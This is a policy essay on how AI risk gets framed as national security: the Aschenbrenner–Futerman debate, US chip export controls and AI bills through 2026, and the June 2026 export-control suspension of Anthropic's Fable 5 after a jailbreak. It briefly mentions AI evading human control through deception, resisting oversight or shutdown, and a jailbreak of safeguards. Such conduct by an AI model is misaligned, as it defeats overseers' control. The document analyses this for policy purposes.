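Part of Sears's argument is true by definition. Sears defined macrosecuritization failure as an inadequate response to the danger, so we learn nothing about the world from the statement that such failure leaves humanity in danger.

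His causal claim, that national securitization leads to failure, is different because it could be wrong. But to test it, a researcher has to establish which framing prevailed without looking at how the case ended. That is difficult, since the best evidence that leaders put humanity first is usually that they signed an agreement. "Great-power consensus" has a similar problem, because a consensus on restraint is already close to an agreement. The Baruch Plan, for example, would look like humanity securitization to someone who had read only Baruch's speech, but might well look like national securitization to someone who had read only his terms.

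The cases are also few and closely related, with four of the ten concerning nuclear weapons and two concerning the climate. Scholars also disagree about which attempts succeeded. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, hold that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. They find the existing explanations ad hoc and instead examine what such attempts imply about time, in particular that humanity's time may run out.

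A more modest version of Sears's claim is better supported. Leaders who see each other as the main threat rarely give up a weapon they expect to be decisive. The events of 1946 strongly support this, although a realist could have reached the same conclusion without any theory of securitization.

### Aschenbrenner's case for a lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks AI will be such a weapon. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on China in "Situational Awareness", he argues that superintelligence could compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He compares this to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of perhaps 20 or 30 years destroyed a huge Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost 292 people. He thinks a lead of a few years in superintelligence could let a country disable its rival's nuclear weapons.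 He expects China to be able to compete by building power stations and data centers faster than the United States and by stealing the necessary algorithms.

He also argues that a longer lead would make AI development safer. If the two countries are two months apart, he writes, neither will risk slowing down, and both may rush into building systems they cannot control. If the United States is two years ahead, it can use six months of that lead to make its systems safe. He considers a safety treaty "fanciful", because governments that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also see that falling behind could mean permanent defeat, and either could break the treaty with a secret crash program. He argues that the arms control of the 1980s was stable because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so cheating would gain either side little. A country could gain far more by cheating on an agreement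 to eliminate weapons entirely, or on one made while technology is changing fast.

He does want the United States to offer China a deal eventually, once it is clear that the United States will win. China would accept safety rules and give up the race in return for a share of the benefits and a promise of noninterference. In the following chapter, *IV. The Project*, he compares a broader offer to other countries with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. He also predicts that a government-led program will be under way by 2027 or 2028.

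Aschenbrenner's point about cheating explains the historical cases about as well as Sears's theory does.

| | What a cheat could gain | Could others find out? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy, 1946 | A decisive weapon | Only with intrusive inspection | No agreement |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | A weapon of limited use to a nuclear power | Not reliably | Agreement, with massive Soviet cheating |
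| Missile defense, 1972 | Some protection, until the rival built more missiles | Yes, mostly by satellite | Agreement that lasted 30 years |
| CFCs, 1987 | Cheap chemicals | Yes, by measuring the air | Agreement still in force |

The CFC treaty has had cheats too. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of a banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the rise to eastern China. The emissions soon fell. The episode damaged the ozone layer a little but did not threaten any country's survival, so no country had reason to abandon the treaty over it.

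### Futerman's reply

In a 2024 essay, Gideon Futerman, who works on catastrophic risks, applied Sears's theory to Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness". He counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". By his count, the word "existential" appears seven times, but it clearly refers to the risk that AI poses to humanity only once, and it describes the race with China three times. Futerman concludes that Aschenbrenner presents China as the threat and the United States as what needs protection. Leaders who accept that description will believe they are in a race even if the other side is not racing, and will treat a pause as surrender.

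His best argument is that governments that believe they are in a race for survival find it very hard to slow down, even when they are far ahead. The Manhattan Project continued after it became clear that Germany had no bomb, and in the late 1950s Americans worried about a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favor although the United States was ahead. Aschenbrenner's plan to use the lead for safety work requires officials to fear China enough to build the program and then relax enough to delay it.

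Futerman also disputes that a treaty is hopeless. A treaty in 1946 would have required the United States to give up the bomb, but nobody has superintelligence yet, so neither the United States nor its rival would be giving up an advantage it holds. And if superintelligence could cancel out nuclear deterrence, the country that was behind might attack before its rival finished building it, which would give both a selfish reason to stop. This argument is based on national security as much as Aschenbrenner's is, which is in some tension with Futerman's view that national securitization closes off cooperation.

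The history that Aschenbrenner relies on also weakens his argument. From 1945 to 1949, the United States had the kind of lead he recommends and offered the Soviet Union a deal, but the Soviet Union did not trust the offer and built a bomb. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came two decades later, when both countries had thousands of warheads, and it restrained countries that had none. That makes it poor evidence that a great power will accept permanent inferiority in return for a promise. China would have to trust a country with overwhelming power to keep its word, even though nobody could force that country to do so.

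Futerman, however, says little about how governments could detect a secret AI program, and Zaidi and Dafoe expect AI to be harder to verify than nuclear technology. Futerman also admits that he has not fully defended the claim that securitizing AI on humanity's behalf is feasible. When a commenter objected that he had tried to prove by definition that national securitization is dangerous, he agreed that he had put it poorly and called Sears's definition slippery.

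Much of the disagreement is about how likely a country is to keep control of the AI it builds. Cheating on a treaty is as tempting as Aschenbrenner says if a secret program would probably produce a superintelligence that obeys its makers, but if the superintelligence would probably be uncontrollable, a country that cheated would lose along with everyone else. Aschenbrenner takes the risk of losing control seriously but thinks a lead of a year or two would probably be enough to manage it. A leader who doubted that could want a treaty even while putting the national interest first.

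It is hard to tell how much influence Aschenbrenner's essay has had. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (May 2026), Dubach checked the essay's forecasts and found the ones about computing and energy more convincing than the political ones, most of which had not come true or had turned out the opposite way. For example, the United States had loosened some export controls on chips, while Aschenbrenner had expected stricter ones. His date for the government program has not yet passed.

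### Who speaks for humanity?

Sears and Futerman both think it is safer to talk about protecting humanity than about protecting the nation. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, doubt this because somebody has to decide what threatens humanity and what everyone must put up with to stop it, and the people who decide will probably be those who already have power. They fear that security for humanity could become the work of "a global security elite" within the existing international hierarchy. They point out that colonizers excluded some people from "humanity", and that liberal governments have justified wars as protecting human life. They also worry about treating every remote risk as an urgent threat, because emergency measures against things that might happen have no obvious limit.

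The nuclear cases partly support them. Baruch spoke in the name of humanity but proposed that his own country disarm last. India has always refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbids them to others. But a treaty that favors the powerful can also protect other people. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and six decades later nine did. The treaty deserves some of the credit, along with American security guarantees to allies.

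Sears accepted part of this criticism. Belfield quotes him as writing that his own work was "guilty of papering-over difference" and that global priorities need a discussion that includes the whole world.

The same question arises for any treaty on superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research until development can proceed safely. Two countries with leading AI companies would then have the most say over what everybody else may build. The negotiators of the ozone treaty faced a milder version of this problem, since rich countries had caused most of the damage and poorer ones wanted refrigerators. They gave developing countries ten extra years to comply and, in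 1990, created a fund to cover their costs. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992.

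## Which AI measures has the national security argument carried in Washington?

During the Cold War, American officials defended arms treaties at home as good for national security. Since 2022, officials have defended much of the federal government's action on AI the same way, and most of the measures that lasted limit what China can buy. Officials have also cited national security as a reason to loosen those limits.

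| Date | Measure | Threat named | Legal route | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct. 2022 | Controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools | Chinese military power, human rights abuses | Commerce Department rule | In force, with many changes |
| Oct. 2023 | Reporting duty for developers of large models | Weapons, cyberattacks, AI evading human control | Executive order under the Defense Production Act | Revoked Jan. 2025 |
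| Jan. 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Adversaries' use of advanced AI | Commerce rule | Never enforced |
| Sept. 2025 | AI Risk Evaluation Act | Loss of control, foreign attack and others | Senate bill | Not law |
| Dec. 2025 | AI sections of the defense act | Chinese AI, theft of models, future AI | Statute | In force |
| Jan. 2026 | Easing of H200 chip sales | Loss of America's lead in AI | Commerce rule | In force |
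| Jan. 2026 | Remote Access Security Act | China renting chips it cannot buy | House bill | Passed the House |
| Nov. 2026 | Limits on remote access to chips | The same | Commerce rule | Announced |
| Dec. 2026 | AI Overwatch, Chip Security and MATCH Acts | China getting chips and the tools to make them | Bills joined to the defense bill | Awaiting final votes |

### The first chip controls

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses exports, announced the first broad controls on AI chips for China. In its press release, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the bureau said the aim was to limit China's ability to buy or make high-end chips "used in military applications". In the rule itself, it also cited weapons of mass destruction and human rights abuses. Three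 weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

Commerce used an interim final rule, which can bind companies before the public has commented on it. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Implements New Chinese Supercomputer and Semiconductor Manufacturing Export Controls* (2022), all the controls were in effect by November. Companies needed a license to send China the most advanced chips and certain equipment for making them. The rule also covered some foreign products made with American technology, which was essential because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes Nvidia's best chips.

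Nvidia soon designed a chip for China that stayed just inside the limits by exchanging data with other chips more slowly. Commerce closed that gap in October 2023 with rules based mainly on a score called total processing performance, which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 4,800, the new threshold for the strictest controls.

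### A reporting duty under a wartime law

Biden's October 2023 order on AI also relied on a national security power. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, lets a president direct industry and demand information from it for national defense. Biden used it to make companies report on any planned or existing model that might seriously threaten national security or public safety. His examples were models that could carry out powerful cyberattacks, help people make biological weapons, or permit "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception.

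Biden's 2023 executive order put loss of control on a federal list of security threats and created a legal duty to report. Until officials settled on a technical definition, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Companies had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected model weights, and how the models did in safety tests, but the models did not have to pass. Critics in Congress and industry objected that Biden was stretching a wartime law to regulate software in peacetime.

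In September 2024 Commerce proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. It had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the same day he revoked Biden's order on climate security.

### The control on model weights

A week before leaving office, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule. It extended the license requirement for advanced chips to the whole world, with exceptions for close allies and limits on how many chips most other countries could import. The Bureau of Industry and Security also added a control on the weights of certain closed-weight models, whose developers keep the weights private. This control applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and would have been the first export control on AI model weights, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Officials feared that adversaries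 would use such models to develop weapons, attack computer networks and run mass surveillance.

Of all the export rules, this one came closest to addressing loss of control, because it covered the models themselves. Guarding weights can help keep a dangerous model from spreading, and perhaps from copying itself. But the rule governed only where the weights could go, so a company could train an untested model in Virginia and run it there without a license. The rule also exempted models whose weights anyone can download, even though nobody can recall those weights after release.

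Companies had 120 days to comply. On May 13, 2025, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) reports that Under Secretary of Commerce Jeffrey Kessler told officials not to enforce it. The administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with other countries. The Commerce Department promised a replacement. The idea of controlling models returned in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to comply with export controls.

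### Selling the H200

Trump's chip policy changed direction several times. In April 2025 his administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weakened chip designed to satisfy the 2023 rule. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. On December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200.

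Commerce carried this out in January 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Its policy had been to presume denial of such licenses, but it now decides case by case for chips that score under 21,000 and stay below a limit on memory speed. The H200 scores about 15,800, more than three times the 2023 threshold. AMD's MI325X, the other chip that Commerce names, scores about 20,900, so officials seem to have set the limit just above it. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are well over the limit.

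The exporter must show that its sales to China will not delay chips for American customers. Shipments of a chip such as the H200 to China may not exceed half of what the company has shipped to customers in the United States. The Chinese buyer must screen remote users of the chips. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, but only to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the license application states. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* also lists a 25 percent tariff as a condition.

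Commerce said all this was needed to "ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. The claim had legal consequences. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce change export rules without asking for public comment. Officials had used that power to restrict chips quickly in 2022, and Commerce used it here to allow more chip exports. Trump had also ordered agencies to cut ten regulations for each new one, but Commerce exempted this rule because its "primary direct benefit is to improve national security".

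### Two security arguments about the same chip

In a statement from the Bureau of Industry and Security, Kessler argued that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Supporters want Chinese developers to keep using American chips and software because Nvidia can spend the revenue on research while Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei lose customers. Opponents reply that computing power is what China's AI companies and armed forces most lack, and that the H200 supplies it. Senate Democrats pressed Trump on the controls when Xi came to Washington in September, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

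The two sides disagree mainly about what Chinese companies would do without American chips. If Huawei could soon make enough good chips of its own, refusing to sell would give away a market and barely slow China down; otherwise, each H200 sold would add to what China can train. Money also affects the argument, because Nvidia wants the sales and the government takes a share. Neither side needs a view on whether the models trained on these chips will stay under human control.

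The dispute doesn't fit a simple claim that security framing produces export controls. The same administration that talked constantly about winning the AI race relaxed the best-known controls. The framing seems to have focused Washington's argument on how to stay ahead of China without settling the answer. Sales also depended on more than Washington's permission. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by December 2026.

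### Why AI measures end up in the defense bill

Congress passes few laws on technology, but it has passed a National Defense Authorization Act every year for more than half a century. When Trump vetoed one in December 2020, both houses overrode him. Members therefore try to attach other bills to the act, and a national security bill fits there better than most. The Export Control Reform Act became law as part of the defense act for 2019.

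The National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, bars the Defense Department from using AI from China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. It names the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Legis1. A team at the department must write standards for testing and securing the models the department buys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. The National Security Agency must publish guidance on protecting advanced AI from theft or sabotage by foreign states.

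Section 1535, the most forward-looking of these measures, creates a committee of senior defense officials to forecast the development of AI, study rivals' progress and plan for systems as advanced as artificial general intelligence, which Lawfare describes as AI that could automate most jobs that need human thinking. The committee must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*. Its report could lead the Pentagon to consider loss of control seriously. But the section, like the Pentagon's climate roadmaps, mainly binds the government, and companies can keep building models as before.

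### The chip bills of 2026

Export law was written for goods that cross borders, but a Chinese company can use an American chip in Malaysia over the internet. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department require licenses for such access. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026, according to Introl, and it then waited in the Senate. In June, two House members introduced the milder Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspicious customers, according to IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026).

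The Commerce Department issued a rule on its own in November. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes the rule as closing the loophole. A statute would probably give such a rule a firmer legal basis.

Three other bills have gone further. As Faisal describes them, the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips. It also includes provisions on remote access. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML in the Netherlands, and give allied governments 150 days to adopt similar controls.

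The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require a way to track advanced chips abroad. The options include inspections, statements from companies, and signals from the chips. For example, a trusted server can time a chip's reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometers away. The chip industry's trade association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026, but Representative Bill Foster said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Of the three bills, this one might also help with loss of control, since anyone checking a future limit on AI training would need to know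 where the chips are.

In 2025, when the security case for such bills was much the same, Nvidia, with White House support, got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the defense bill. Supporters tried again in July 2026, and Beijing protested (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In November, news broke that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with a former executive of a Singapore data center company whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Huang says he does not believe she is a Chinese agent. Lawmakers told The Straits Times that the news made legislation more likely (*Nvidia spy allegations likely to spur laws to tighten China’s access*, 2026), and within days House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*,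 2026).

On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the three bills to the defense bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Leaders expected to release the full defense bill within days, but it still needed final votes in both houses and either Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. The security argument had won the three bills strong support before the scandal, but the scandal probably helped them past an opponent that had defeated the same argument a year earlier.

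Scott opened a hearing with Huang that day by describing a race "to control machine intelligence" that America could not afford to lose. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, says she wants to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and will fight for that in the next Congress. She then sets that subject aside and says that, whatever people think about regulating AI, she has not met an American who wants China's military to have American AI. The coalition behind the chip bills holds together because its members agree on this point and do not have to agree about what American companies may build.

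### Bills to test the models

Members of Congress have also used the security argument for safety standards. In December 2024 Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act, which would have created an office to check that developers of the largest models guarded against the use of those models in biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber attacks. The bill did not cover loss of control. It died when that Congress ended a few weeks later, so its failure is weak evidence about how persuasive the security argument is.

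The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act is a better test of the national security argument. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. Under the bill, the Energy Department, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, would run a program to test the most advanced models, with classified testing where necessary. A company that deployed such a model without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill defines a loss-of-control scenario as one in which a system acts against its instructions, goes beyond the limits its operators set, or resists oversight or shutdown. The department would also have to give Congress options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization.

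The senators listed national security first among the dangers, but they also named public safety, civil liberties and jobs. Their bill has had more than a year to advance but has not become law, and it is not one of the three bills that Scott cleared for the defense act. In June 2026 Amodei was still asking Congress to require independent tests. The bill would impose heavy obligations on American companies, and the White House has wanted fewer rules for them, so its lack of progress may have little to do with how the senators described the danger. But Nvidia also fought the chip bills hard, and those are close to passing.

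Senators also tried to use the defense bill to pass an antitrust exemption for AI, which has a less obvious connection with safety. Gold reported in September that the idea had become more important as the argument over AI safety grew (*Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). Competitors that agree to slow down together risk an antitrust lawsuit, so an exemption could make such an agreement easier, depending on how Congress wrote it.

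### Chinese models in American companies

Export controls cannot keep out a model that a foreign company gives away. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Record's "US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen" (November 2026) says the chairmen named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They found that companies chose these models because they were cheap, easy to customize and good.

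The chairmen called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models as a substitute. The worry is reasonable, since a developer could hide a flaw in a model that thousands of companies then rely on. But switching to American models would leave the main loss-of-control problem in place, because the developer of an open model, whether Chinese or American, cannot withdraw it or limit what people do with it.

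### The next Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January. Any bill that has not become law by then will have to be reintroduced. The law firm WilmerHale, in "The 2026 Midterms and AI" (November 2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Candidates of both parties campaigned on lost jobs, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that voters blamed on data centers. These ordinary political complaints may do more to produce a law on AI companies than the security argument has so far.

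Transformer's "What the blue tsunami means for AI policy" (November 2026) argues that strong AI legislation is much more likely than before but would still need Trump's signature. Without it, supporters would need two-thirds of both houses, including many Republicans. In the past month Republicans have shown that they will defy Nvidia over China, but not yet that they would vote in similar numbers to let the government keep an American model off the market. Sponsors of a testing law could try to put it in the next defense bill, which is harder to veto. They would then have to persuade the armed services committees that an American company's model can be a threat to the country.

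## What happened when export controls were applied to an AI model?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, an American company, to stop foreigners from using its two newest models. The department treated the models as a threat to the country without waiting for Congress. Anthropic turned them off for everyone. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that let companies choose whether to show the government their models before release.

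### The order of June 2

White House officials had been discussing checks on new models since the spring, when the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview worried them. On May 6 Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said that companies might release future models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration must approve a medicine before it can be sold, so Hassett seemed to be promising compulsory approval for AI models.

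The draft order that leaked two weeks later was much milder. According to PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026), companies could voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before release, and the text could not be read as authorizing compulsory licenses. Trump still called off the signing a few hours before the ceremony. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former chief AI adviser, David Sacks, had reportedly objected to parts of the order. Trump said he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

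The version he signed on June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, cut the 90 days to 30 and still said that it must not be read as a licensing law. Sacks told critics it was not an "FDA for AI", according to NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026). The order gave the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects military networks, the job of deciding which models the government should review. The NSA would use classified benchmarks of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency would design the voluntary review by August 1.

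The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, got only a consulting role. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was already testing models under agreements with their developers. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes the order as voluntary in form but says it set up a substantial process for reviewing models.

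Trump wrote in the order that nothing in its section on model reviews authorized a licensing requirement, but he left in place the powers agencies already had under other laws. The Commerce Department could use one of those powers within hours.

### Three days on the market

On June 9 Anthropic released one model in two versions. The public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who used it to defend computer networks. Less than three months earlier, the company had judged that no existing safeguards would make such a model fit for general release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic said that the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute had helped to test the new safeguards. teiss' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to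 foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had approved the release.

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. From then on, the company needed a license before letting any foreign national use either version anywhere in the world, including foreigners living in the United States and its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) reports that the company may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

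Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both versions worldwide that evening. Americans lost access too, although the letter did not forbid them to use the models.

### What each side said about the bypass

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and officials heard about it. Both sides agree that this is how the dispute began, but they disagree about how much the jailbreak let people do and how Anthropic reacted to the news.

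Sacks said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts his claim that the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused because it put a consumer product ahead of safety. Another official told Politico that the government had turned to export controls only after pleading with the company for hours. A third blamed the company's "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

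Lutnick based his letter on a related danger, that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Officials also thought Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

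Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, the company said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the demonstration it had reviewed turned up a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that recalling models over such findings would prevent every leading company from releasing new ones.

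Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), acknowledged that in one case the model had also shown how an attacker could exploit a flaw. But it said that every model the company tried could do the same, including much weaker ones. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders signed an open letter that also said other models could do this.

Outsiders cannot fully settle the matter, because the government has not published its evidence and Anthropic was judging its own product. Anthropic's claim is more specific, since it named the other models it had tested, and anyone with access to them and to Amazon's report could check it. Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers agreed its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. But the officials had some reason to worry. Anthropic itself described the model as better than almost any human expert at finding and exploiting software flaws,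 and it expected that somebody would eventually find a much broader jailbreak. On June 12, an official who learned of one hole in the safeguards could not have known whether there were larger ones. That uncertainty is a decent argument for a pause of a few days while experts investigated, but a weaker one for a ban with no end date.

### The return of the models

Members of Congress learned about the order from the news. On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence and criteria he had used, whether other public models had the same capability, and whether the Commerce Department had tested them all against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026).

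On June 26 Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of those institutions and of Anthropic could use it too. He did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. That order would make little sense if officials had feared what the model might do by itself. It makes more sense if they were mainly worried about who had it, because the government had vetted these users and wanted them to find and repair weaknesses in their own networks.

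The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, nineteen days after the order. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 percent of the time. The filter also blocked more harmless requests from programmers.

The government and Anthropic negotiated the terms in private. According to the Atlantic Council, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models, while Mythos 5 would stay restricted to approved American organizations. In its own published list, Anthropic promised to give officials early access to major new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. It also promised to work with them toward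 a voluntary industry-wide standard.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for how serious a jailbreak is, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed score depends on how much the jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. With an agreed scale, both sides in the June 12 argument would have known what to measure, though that would not have ended the argument.

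### Is using a model the same as exporting it?

The Commerce Department acted under the Export Administration Regulations, which govern the sale and transfer of many American goods, software and technologies to foreigners. The law can also treat sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which lawyers call a deemed export. For example, an engineer in California who shows such technology to a Chinese colleague in the same office may be exporting it to China.

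The department can apply the rules to a single company by sending an "is informed" letter, which tells the company that it now needs a license for a particular item. The letter takes effect immediately, without public comment. Officials had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first known use of export controls against a particular AI model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

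Lutnick cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that nobody had previously used these grounds to require a license for every foreigner. The rule on military intelligence names countries such as China and Russia, but the letter also covered Canadians.

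A more basic difficulty is that customers of Fable 5 never receive the model. Its weights stay on a server, and customers send it questions and get answers back. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that access to a capability crosses the border, while the technology stays in the United States. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Commerce Department's export bureau had treated remote use of software as not an export if the customer did not get the code or the technology behind it. Cloud companies have relied on those opinions since. The House seems to have read the law the same way, since it passed the Remote Access Security Act in January to give the department power over remote use.

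Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* compares using Fable 5 with receiving ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a computer turns it into object code, which it can run. Giving a foreigner in the United States controlled source code is a deemed export, but giving them object code is not, even though a skilled engineer can work backward from object code to source code. Someone who only asks Fable 5 questions learns even less about how it works than someone with object code can learn about a program.

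The government could reply that access to a model can give away part of what makes it valuable, because a rival laboratory can ask it a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Rozenshtein also suggested that some answers could count as controlled technology, such as information needed to build a regulated tool for cyberattacks. This would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify a ban on all use by foreigners only if Anthropic's filters could not block them. He thought the order had a plausible legal basis on its face, while the Harvard essay called it novel and uncertain.

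A control on the model's weights alone would have been easier to defend in court. But it would have affected only employees who handle the weights, and Rozenshtein warns that it might have shut out some of the people who could fix the problem. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the order, and the Commerce Department lifted it a week later.

### A request to OpenAI

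OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still off the market. Two White House offices asked the company to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its release. About 20 partners got access at first, and Sam Altman told employees that officials were approving access "customer by customer", according to Quartz (2026).

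Officials worried that foreign militaries or spies might use GPT-5.6 to find weaknesses in software, according to DW. They had much the same concern about Anthropic's models. OpenAI agreed to the request but said that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from network defenders and others.

CAISI then tested the model, while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9. A source told Axios that the administration had given the company permission, but a White House official denied it, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of a release was entirely up to the company (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

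The official was legally right, because OpenAI had received a request, not an order. But OpenAI had good reason to agree, having just seen its main rival lose two models after turning down a request from the same government.

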